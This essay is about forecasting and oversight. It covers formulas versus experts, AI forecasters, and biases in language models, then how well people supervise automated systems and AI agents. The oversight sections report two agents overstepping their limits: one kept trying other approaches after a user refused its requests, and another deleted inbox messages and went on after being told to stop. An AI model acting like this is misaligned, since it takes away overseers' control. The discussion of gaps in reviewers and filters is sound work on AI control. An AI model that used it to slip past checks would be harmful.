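A statistical rule can improve on one person's judgement more than a group can, because its weights come from recorded outcomes rather than anyone's impression. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas, such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 such studies and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on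 the analysis, the formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the clinicians were clearly better in 6% to 16%. Clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when they had also interviewed the person.

Part of the explanation is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same case. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg used the judgements of 29 clinicians who had each classified 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic from their personality profiles. For each clinician, he built a formula to predict that clinician's judgements, without using the correct diagnoses. Most of the formulas diagnosed the patients more accurately than the clinicians they were modelled on. Each formula kept the clinician's way of weighing the evidence, including any bias, but removed the inconsistency from one case to the next.

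Clinicians had usually noticed the right things but combined them inconsistently, so the formulas' success is less damning for them than it first appears. Someone also had to choose what the formula would take into account, and that person usually knew the subject.

Meehl gave the classic example of when to overrule a formula. The formula predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the prediction. But people find too many exceptions. In studies where clinicians saw the formula's prediction and could depart from it, they usually did worse than if they had always followed it.

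A change in circumstances can make a rule unreliable in every case at once, as a broken leg does in a single case. In 2021, Samuel Finlayson and colleagues described a program that the University of Michigan's hospital used to warn staff when a patient seemed to be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The hospital had to switch it off in April 2020 because it was raising so many false alarms. Covid had changed the mix of patients, and fever no longer indicated sepsis in the way it had in the records used to build the program. Somebody has to watch for such changes, because the rule itself gives no sign of them.

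Using a rule can change the circumstances it depends on. When the Central Electricity Generating Board doubled its engineers' estimates of repair times, the correction depended on the engineers continuing to underestimate. If they had learned about the doubling and allowed for it, the Board's forecasts would have worsened.

### Which biases an analyst can remove

Where there are too few records for a formula, as with most rare risks, analysts must build models from experts' estimates. In *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015) sorted the biases that affect such estimates by how easily an analyst can correct them. The easy ones come from a poor strategy for combining information, so the analyst can ask the expert for each piece separately and combine them herself. Biases that affect the individual pieces are hard to correct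 with logic, decomposition or training, though good technique can reduce them.

| Error | Difficulty | What the analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate neglect | Easy | Ask for the base rate and the strength of the evidence separately |
| The error in the Linda problem | Easy | Ask how likely one event is, then how likely the other is given the first |
| Ignoring regression to the mean | Easy | Ask for the spread and the correlation, and calculate the prediction |
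| Anchoring | Hard | Avoid suggesting a number, or use experts who start from different ones |
| Availability | Hard | Supply statistics and counterexamples |
| Overconfidence | Hard | Start with the extremes, and ask how the truth could lie beyond them |
| Wishful thinking | Hard | Use experts with different points of view, and offer imaginary bets |

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt seem too optimistic in thinking that people readily accept the easy corrections once they see the logic. Fewer than half of Kahneman and Tversky's untrained students accepted the argument about Linda. But an analyst can make the correction without the expert's agreement. If one of Eddy's doctors gives her the base rate, the detection rate and the false alarm rate, she can calculate the 7.8% herself.

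The hard biases then affect the inputs. If the doctor remembers several recent cancers vividly and puts the base rate at 5% instead of 1%, the same calculation gives 30%.

Overconfidence is one of the hard biases. To reduce it when estimating the height of next year's worst flood, for example, an analyst can name a height and ask how likely the flood is to exceed it. The more common method is to name a probability and ask for the corresponding height. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that two sets of experiments found less overconfidence when the analyst named the height.

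The imaginary bets test for wishful thinking. An expert who has said that a project is equally likely to cost more or less than £10 million should not mind which side of that figure she bets on. Most experts do prefer one side, and the analyst can then persuade them to move the figure until they have no preference. But all biases that come from wanting a particular result are classed as hard to correct, and an expert with a stake in the project can also tailor her answers to the bets.

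### Questioning a panel of experts

Experts who simply sit down and talk may make one another worse. The first figure anyone mentions can anchor the rest, and a group that leans one way at the start often leans further by the end. Analysts working on the risks of nuclear power plants developed a procedure to avoid this, which Montibeller and von Winterfeldt outline:

1. The experts meet and exchange views and concerns about a particular risk.
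2. Each expert studies it separately.
3. They meet again and explain their approaches, without revealing any probabilities.
4. The analysts question each expert individually and record that expert's probabilities.
5. The analysts display the results, the experts discuss their disagreements, and anyone who needs to revise an estimate does so.
6. The analysts average the individual estimates. The experts don't have to agree.

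This order lets the experts share information before they share conclusions, so their random errors stay more nearly independent until the analysts have recorded their estimates. Averaging also preserves disagreement. If one expert is sure that a pipe will fail at low pressure and another is sure that it will fail only at high pressure, the combined estimate covers both possibilities and is less overconfident than either expert's own. However, the final figure may be one that nobody on the panel believes.

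The procedure's accuracy on reactor accidents is hard to judge because so few happen. The evidence is better for a related method, Delphi, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see a summary of the others' answers, and revise their own over several rounds. In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright counted the studies that had compared Delphi with alternatives. Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate estimates in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. Delphi did not consistently beat other structured procedures, so having some structure may matter more than using this particular one.

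An average also gives the worst expert as much weight as the best. Roger Cooke's method tests experts on questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or soon will, and gives more weight to those who do well. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 commissioned studies that had used the method. They set the weights with most of the test questions and checked the results on the rest. In 26 of the 33 studies, the weighted combination scored better than a plain average on a measure that rewards both calibration and narrow ranges. Its calibration was slightly worse, and most of the gain came from narrower ranges. Cooke has an interest in the result, and doing well on test questions about pipes is only indirect evidence that an expert can judge the risk of a meltdown.

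### Machines that forecast

In the last two years, AI forecasters have become the most serious rivals to skilled human forecasters. They use large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text by predicting the next word. A forecasting program typically has one or more of these models search for news, look up base rates and produce several estimates, which it then combines.

The cleanest comparison comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which recruits "Pros" with excellent records. In early 2026, as Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes, ten Pros and the ten best of 173 bots answered the same 99 questions, on subjects from petrol prices to elections. Metaculus combined each side's forecasts and scored the bots against the Pros. On a yes-or-no question the score is

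100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

The bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the difference between them and the Pros could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots had averaged −20. If the Pros gave a 70% chance to something that then happened, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it 69%.

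The Pros were closer on 64% of the questions, but when the bots were closer, their margin was often larger. Nine of the ten Pros individually outscored every bot. Metaculus also tested teams of bots. The best single bot scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and much larger teams did worse. The error formula predicts roughly this pattern if bots share many of their errors and the weaker bots add new ones. The ten highest-placed outside developers who answered a survey all used models from the same OpenAI family.

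By summer, AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on another test, ForecastBench. It sets questions about data series, such as share prices, and questions from prediction markets, which are often about one-off events. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, put superforecasters well ahead on the market questions in the spring, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and that one, from the company Cassi AI, ranked slightly above the superforecaster median on market questions. But the superforecasters last answered questions for the benchmark in 2024, so the Institute has to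 estimate how they would have done on the new ones. It plans to question them again this autumn.

On 5 September, an AI reportedly won the Metaculus Cup, a four-month contest open to anyone. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* names the winner as a bot that Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built in under 150 hours. AIs also came second and fifth. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* likewise reports two AIs in the top places. Both are press accounts, not Metaculus's own results, and neither gives scores, so the size of the win is unclear.

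The Cup is also weaker evidence than the match against the Pros. Entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and they earn points for keeping their forecasts close to the truth over a long time, which favours a program that updates reliably. In the spring Cup, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants. It also came 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, so everyone who beat it had answered that many, while most of those it beat had not.

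Together, these results put the best AI forecasters about level with the best people on questions that resolve within months. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its Pros by mid-2027, so progress has probably been faster than it expected.

Much of the machines' advantage comes from how much research they can do. People often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, but a machine can do that analysis. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's program read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian electoral board's documents.

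Developers can also give a program practice that no person could have. They show it only the information available before a past event, score its forecast, change its instructions and run it again on the same question. A person who knows the outcome can't forget it and start afresh, and hindsight bias spoils any attempt to imagine not knowing it. Practising on past events makes up for much of the shortage of feedback, at least for kinds of event that have happened often enough.

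### Do language models repeat human errors?

A machine that forecasts as well as a person may still share the person's biases, which would make it much less useful as a check. Yang Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two of OpenAI's older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for 18 classic biases. The models answered as people typically do in almost half of the experiments. GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on problems with a clear mathematical solution, but more biased on problems that depend on preferences, such as how much risk to accept.

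Language models may inherit biases from the people who wrote the text they learn from, or the biases may come from the demands of the task, if similar shortcuts work well on similar problems. If they come from the task, a machine trained without any human text might make some of the same mistakes.

Itay Itzhak and colleagues (2025) investigated which stage of training gives language models their biases. A model first learns to predict text (pretraining), then learns from examples how to follow instructions (fine-tuning). The team took two models with different pretraining, swapped their fine-tuning examples, and measured more than thirty biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning. This result doesn't settle whether models inherit the biases from human text or develop them from the task of predicting it, since pretraining involves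 both. To separate the two, researchers would have to keep the task and change the text.

Some direct evidence supports the role of task demands. In 2024 Thomas McCoy, Griffiths and colleagues gave GPT-4 messages in a simple cipher. It decoded 51% of them correctly when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding steps are the same. Favouring likely sentences helps a model predict text, so training in effect gives it a strong base rate, which it applies even when the cipher determines the answer.

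Some errors fit neither explanation very well. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave language models and people the same moral dilemmas. The models preferred harm from doing nothing to harm from acting more often than people did, a tendency called omission bias. Most models, unlike people, also leaned towards answering "no", so reversing the question could reverse their advice. The team compared models before and after the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots, and traced both biases to that process.

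So inheritance is the more natural explanation for the biases about preferences, where there is often no right answer to pull a model away from what people write. The demands of the task better explain the cipher result. Fine-tuning can add other errors, which developers could presumably change most easily. But most of this evidence comes from models that are now old, and tests of single answers may reveal little about a forecasting program that does research and combines many estimates. Telling the Future still finds that such programs are sometimes overconfident and sometimes misapply probability.

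The most worrying shared error in 2026 is underestimating AI progress. The tournament's superforecasters did so, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that the best AI forecasters have too. Earlier this summer, both gave only a 5% chance that within the year AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics.

The cause may be a method that people and AIs have both adopted, rather than human text or limited computation. In its standard instructions, Metaculus tells its bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. That is usually sound advice, and two thirds of the yes-or-no questions in its spring tournament resolved "no". But it fails in a fast-changing field, much as the hospital's program failed when Covid arrived. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that instructing an AI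 to assume fast progress doesn't help, because the AI raises all its estimates about AI without working out what fast progress would imply. Fischhoff and Bar-Hillel's participants responded to a prompt in a similarly undiscriminating way.

Averaging the judgements of people and machines does not remove a bias they share. If a person and a machine each have a bias of 0.10 in the same direction and independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.20, each has a mean squared error of 0.05 alone, and their average has an error of 0.03. Adding more judges like them would reduce the error further, but never below 0.01. If the two biases pointed in opposite directions, the average would have an error of 0.02, and adding more such pairs would bring it towards zero.

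### What is left for people

Machines have forecast well mainly on questions that somebody else chose, and people can choose the wrong question. For example, a council considering a levee might ask how much flood damage to expect if it builds one. The correct answer could be "more than average", because councils build levees where floods are worst. The council needs to know how much damage the levee would prevent. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found AIs significantly worse at conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") than at ordinary ones. The Institute is now studying causal questions with a computer strategy game, which researchers can replay with one decision changed. Toby Shevlane of the forecasting company Mantic told Hürriyet Daily News that the most advanced models can already formulate their own questions. That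 may help people notice risks they had missed, but they will still have to decide for themselves which outcomes they care about.

A probability alone doesn't determine what to do either. Suppose that evacuating a town costs £1 million and prevents £20 million of harm if the river floods. Evacuation is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 5%. If the harm is valued at £100 million instead, the threshold falls to 1%, so a forecast of 3% would justify evacuating only at the higher valuation. Better forecasting can't determine how much a life or a lost home should count. The omission bias in chatbots is a reason for care here, because a system biased towards inaction could favour staying while appearing only to report the risk.

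Somebody also has to judge when to trust the machine. Its record covers questions that resolve within months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that human judgement is still better over periods of years, though competent AI forecasters have not existed for long enough to test this. For a dam that must last a century or a technology with no history, neither people nor machines have a very useful record. The user then has to decide how closely the question resembles those the machine has forecast well, and she can't rely on the machine's confidence to judge this.

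## How well do people supervise automated systems?

When a machine makes the forecast or does the work, people often keep the job of checking it. Oversight is any arrangement in which people check, correct or stop the work of a system or of other people. Participants in most experiments on judgement answer a few questions and know that each one contains a problem to solve. An overseer may have to notice a single problem among hundreds of cases in which nothing is wrong.

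### Keeping watch

In 1943 the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, so the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of their job. *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* (Shalev) describes how people watched a pointer move round a blank dial one step a second and reported when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes. The skips were easy to see, but after half an hour people were detecting about a tenth fewer of them, and their performance kept falling slowly for the rest of a two-hour watch. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement.

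A half-hour break restored performance completely. In another version, people also had to listen for a telephone message. After an hour, they received one telling them to try harder, and they immediately detected many more skips. But warning people in advance that the second hour would include a dangerous period with more signals made no difference.

Shalev concludes that nobody can maintain performance over long periods. That seems too strong, because people who had simply run out of capacity could not have recovered it on request, as they did after the telephone message. But a short burst of effort doesn't show that they could have kept it up for two hours.

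The US Army looked for ways to prevent the decline. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) reports 14 experiments with about 600 National Guard trainees. Each trainee watched a ring of red lamps that lit up in turn and pressed a button when one failed to light. The experiments tested pay, feedback, knowing how long the watch would last, and several other conditions. Rest breaks, supervision by an officer, and having two people share the watch worked best. With a ten-minute break every half hour, trainees did almost as well at the end as at the beginning. Bergum and Lehr thought that motivation explained most of their results and that learning mattered very little in such a simple task.

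Pairs who shared the watch probably did better partly because the experimenters scored each pair as a unit, counting a signal as detected if either person saw it. If each person catches 70% of the signals and their lapses are independent, the pair catches 1 − 0.3² = 91%. Trainees who shared a booth but could not discuss the signals did not do significantly better as individuals than trainees who sat alone.

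Researchers still disagree about what causes the decline in vigilance. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) calls the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology but says that explaining it remains a central problem after more than 75 years. People might become less able to tell a signal from the background, or more reluctant to report one. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025), recent studies have linked the decline more reliably to reluctance and brief lapses of attention than to a reduced ability to distinguish signals. Some researchers attribute the reluctance to falling motivation, which would make the decline at least partly circumstantial.

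Expertise does not seem to prevent the vigilance decrement, the decline in vigilance over time. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* cites studies that found this decline in air traffic control, nuclear power plants, security-camera monitoring and airport baggage screening.

### Rare targets

Even observers who have just come on duty miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when the prevalence (the share of images containing a tool) was 50%, 16% when it was 10%, and 30% when it was 1%.

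Missing rare targets can be a side effect of making fewer mistakes overall. Suppose a baggage screener chooses how suspicious a bag must look before she opens it, and at her usual setting she misses 11% of weapons and opens 11% of harmless bags. If half the bags contain a weapon, no other setting gives fewer mistakes. But if only 10 bags in 1,000 do, this setting produces about 110 mistakes, all but one of them needless searches. If the suspiciousness of harmless and dangerous bags follows two overlapping bell curves, as in the standard model of detection, she makes the fewest mistakes by demanding much stronger evidence before opening a bag. She then makes only eight mistakes in 1,000 bags, but seven of them are missed weapons. Her original setting is better if a missed weapon is 99 times as bad as a needless search.

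Professionals show the same effect. In 2013 Wolfe and three colleagues tested 125 newly trained American airport screeners, who detected a smaller share of threats when at most 5% of the bags contained one than when half did. In the same year Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12% of the cancers. They must have noticed that this was not ordinary work, so extra care may explain some of the improvement.

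Wolfe's group tried several ways of getting people to adopt a better setting, and most of them failed. They succeeded by interrupting the search with short periods in which targets were common and people learned after each answer whether they had been right. For a while afterwards, people detected more of the rare targets. The airport screeners also improved after such a period. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the tendency to miss rare targets disappeared in a simple search task when people could take back their last answer, which suggests that they had been pressing "no" too quickly. But in 2009 Wolfe's group found that with images more like real baggage, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

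People can also see too many threats when real ones are rare. In 2018 David Levari and colleagues showed people a long series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected proposals they would previously have accepted. With the dots, the effect persisted even when the experimenters warned people about it or paid them to be consistent.

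Wolfe and Levari later worked together to explain why their results were opposite. In a 2021 study with Wanyi Lyu and others, they found that the effect depended on feedback. As blue dots became rare, people who learned after each answer whether it was correct became less willing to call an ambiguous dot blue, while people without feedback became more willing. This suggests that an overseer who never finds out whether her alarms were justified may keep raising them as a system becomes safer. She might then report as many problems as before, and nobody could tell from her reports alone that the system had improved. But this applies only to cases she examines properly, and people who check machines often stop examining cases properly.

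### Following the machine

Automation bias means following an automated system's output without checking it enough. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task in which they had to respond to events shown on gauges. Some students also had an automated aid that usually announced the events. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it 65% of the time.

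Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this kind of research in 2010. They distinguished automation bias from complacency, in which people monitor a system too little, mostly because they are busy with other tasks. They found both problems in experts as well as novices. They also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which would make both problems structural limits.

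Some experiments from the preceding decade are less discouraging. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow an aid's wrong instructions, though no more likely to notice events the aid had missed. Working in pairs did not help with either. In another experiment, students made fewer errors when they had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In 2008 Manzey and two colleagues found that people checked an aid more carefully if it had sometimes failed in training. So training and accountability can reduce these errors, although no study has shown that they remove them.

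Not checking can also be sensible. If an aid makes one mistake in 1,000 cases and each check takes £1 worth of somebody's time, checking every case is worthwhile only if a mistake costs more than £1,000. A person who has learned that checking rarely finds anything may be right about the aid's reliability but still misjudge how much a mistake would cost.

Researchers have also studied whether people know when to disagree with an algorithm's advice. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict whether defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again if released before trial, paying them more for accurate predictions. Workers who saw an algorithm's estimate did better than those who didn't, but worse than the algorithm alone. The workers could not tell how accurate their own predictions or the algorithm's were, and they were more inclined to raise the algorithm's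 estimate when the defendant was black. The participants were not judges, so the experiments don't show how well a court would do.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were more accurate than the AI, but it tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate, as happened when clinicians overruled statistical formulas. Most of these experiments used systems far weaker than today's. As systems improve, people's corrections can be expected to help on fewer tasks.

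### Approving an agent's steps

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many agents need the user's permission before certain steps, so supervising them involves judging proposed actions instead of finished predictions.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes what a user must do to decide well whether to approve an agent's request. She has to assess each step as an expert in the task would and foresee unintended effects. She also has to remember the agent's goal, its plan and what it has already done, which can easily exceed the few things a person can hold in working memory. The information is spread over many places and arrives faster than she can read it, and the agent's account of its own reasoning may be wrong. She also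 has her own work to do, which gives her a reason to approve the request.

Users of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve nearly all of its requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that they accept 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Neither figure proves carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of requests deserved refusal. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, so they evidently read some of what it shows them, though they may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval requests altogether.

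Anthropic also tested directly whether people notice danger. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once per session, it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a second AI program that decides whether each action is safe, blocked 89% of the same commands.

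Human reviewers rarely caught the commands that the classifier missed, which is where they would have been most useful. Testers had refused six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, and 15% of those it blocked. If a refusal by either a tester or the classifier had been enough to stop a command, 89.6% of commands would have been stopped, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

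The experiment probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own computers, because the testers worked on a practice system where they had nothing to lose. The drop from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect which testers reached 50 requests, since people who click quickly get through more of them. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. In an earlier article, it reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far, and wrote that replacing careful manual review with the classifier was "arguably a regression".

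An independent experiment found less extreme results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them. One group had to approve or refuse every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight necessary actions through and asked about the other ten. A third group first wrote rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The table shows how often people approved the seven unnecessary actions when asked about them.

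| Action outside the task | Asked about everything | AI model filtered the requests | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
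| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, because a person can be glad that an assistant offers to call the airport even if she didn't ask. Excluding that action, the group that saw everything approved 32% of the unnecessary actions, which is still a lot when the actions include deleting files and reading private messages.

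Fatigue and rarity can't explain much of this. The session lasted about 11 minutes, and seven of the 18 requests were for unnecessary actions. In the second group the proportion was seven out of ten, yet people approved slightly more of the unnecessary actions. The first group spent about eight seconds on each decision. Perhaps they were judging whether an action seemed helpful rather than whether they had asked for it.

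The third group chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, so they mostly put off the decision, and they then approved more than the others did. Selection could explain part of the difference, because people who had chosen "never" for a category did not see those requests. But even including the actions that the rules blocked or allowed automatically, 60% of the unnecessary actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the first. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the third group, so the comparison was not fully random. People in all three groups felt that they had a lot of control.

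Experience seems to change how people supervise agents more than how much they supervise them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users more often let agents act without asking, but also interrupt them more often. These users may be using their attention better, or they may be interrupting agents for reasons unrelated to safety. The data don't show whether they catch more dangerous actions.

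### A fair test of overseers?

Critics object that many of these failures come from the way companies set up the job. An overseer who can't see what a command will do can't judge it well, however attentive she is. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions went through without individual approval, often because users had switched off the requests to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example, a user who approves a request to run a script called "setup" authorises whatever the script contains.

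If this is the main problem, previews of an action's effects should help. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, proposes this as a hypothesis for future experiments, along with the idea that people review each request less closely as requests increase. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary but doubt they are enough. Explanations can be wrong, people rarely read them closely, and a persuasive one can make a user trust the agent when she shouldn't.

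An overseer may also lack the power to enforce her decision. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a user describes refusing several of an agent's requests. The user says the agent then kept trying other approaches, and it was no longer clear whether it was respecting the refusal. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop, even though she had been attentive enough to notice the danger in time.

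Long use of automation may also weaken the skills people need to oversee it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, even though they are expected to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this now applies to AI agents. A 2025 study of Polish endoscopists, who look for precancerous growths in the bowel, offers some evidence from medicine. In examinations without AI, they found growths in 28% of patients before their clinics introduced an AI aid and in 22% afterwards. The study did not randomly assign doctors or patients, so other changes at the clinics could explain some of the drop.

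Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while it is working. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn the new task. Few people have used agents for more than a couple of years.

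People have checked machines successfully in some settings. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, an AI program sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read the riskiest ones. In results published in 2025, this arrangement found 29% more cancers than having two radiologists read every image without AI, and it required 44% fewer readings. The trial didn't test the program working alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added.

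A case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, comes closer to showing what people can add. Workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate, and a program gives them a risk score for each. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores the workers had seen with the correct ones. The workers did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval. Unlike someone who has eight seconds and the name of a script, they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had grounds for doubting a score that did not fit.

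## How should oversight be designed around these limits?

The hotline workers in Allegheny County were in a much better position to doubt a machine than the testers who approved dangerous commands. An organisation that sets up an oversight job therefore partly decides how well people will do it. It can spend money on improving the overseers or the job, and the better choice depends on why overseers fail.

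If overseers' limits are circumstantial, the organisation should spend its money on helping them judge better. They need training on the kinds of case they will meet, prompt feedback on their decisions, a reason to care more about accuracy than speed, and requests that show what an action will do. If the limits are structural, overseers will go on missing things however much they learn, so the organisation should change the task. It can give them fewer decisions, have a second person check independently, set thresholds in advance, and block the most dangerous actions until someone approves them.

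Fixing a threshold in advance means nobody has to set it under pressure. Suppose NASA had decided before the first shuttle flight that any erosion of a seal would ground the fleet. Managers could still have waived the rule, but they would have had to do so openly, and they would have found it harder to describe the erosion as a safety margin.

### One reviewer and 10,000 actions

If a company's AI agents take 10,000 actions a day and one reviewer has eight hours to check them, she has 2.9 seconds per action. That is too little time to read a script, however well she is trained. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports Ben Green's similar concern that people who oversee algorithms such as Gmail's spam protection have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

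Now suppose a filter, a program that looks for suspicious actions, passes 200 of the 10,000 actions to the reviewer and lets the other 9,800 go ahead. The 200 include nine of the ten harmful actions.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Actions to review | 10,000 | 200 |
| Time for each | 2.9 seconds | 144 seconds |
| Harmful actions among them | 10 | 9 |
| Prevalence | 0.1% | 4.5% |

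The extra time should help, and so should the higher prevalence, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If the reviewer catches 80% of the nine harmful actions the filter flags for her, she stops 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 of the original ten. Of the 2.8 that get through, the filter misses one and she misses 1.8.

The 80% figure is the most doubtful part of the example. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and a reviewer who did no better would stop about one harmful action in ten. A professional reviewer with two and a half minutes per action should do better, but we can't know how much better without testing her.

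The example also assumes that every suspicious action can wait until she gets to it, and that the harm is visible in a single action. An agent that leaked a customer database one harmless-looking line at a time might pass both checks. The filter also has to keep catching 90% of the harmful actions, while flagging fewer than 2% of the harmless ones, as the agents and their tasks change.

The company could stop more than seven harmful actions in several ways. A perfect filter would raise the total to eight. A second reviewer who read the same 200 actions independently would raise it to 8.6, because together the two would miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the harmful actions they saw. In practice the gain would be smaller, since some actions would fool both of them. The company could also set the filter to flag more actions. If it sent the reviewer 400 actions, containing 9.8 harmful ones on average, she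 would have 72 seconds for each, and the change would help only if she still caught at least 74% of the harmful ones.

The filter also changes what she should do with actions she hasn't had time to read. Suppose a harmful action costs the company £2,000 and stopping a harmless one costs £20. She should then stop any action with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. An unread action has a 0.1% chance of being harmful in the unfiltered queue, so she should let it through, but a 4.5% chance in the filtered queue, so she should stop it. With the filter in place, the approval screen should therefore block actions when nobody responds in time.

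### The cost of guessing wrong

The filter is worth having whichever answer is right. If the reviewer's limits are structural, it keeps the job within them, and if they are circumstantial, it gives her time to use what she has learned. Clear previews and regular breaks also help in both cases. (Breaks that took up a quarter of her day would still leave her 108 seconds per action.)

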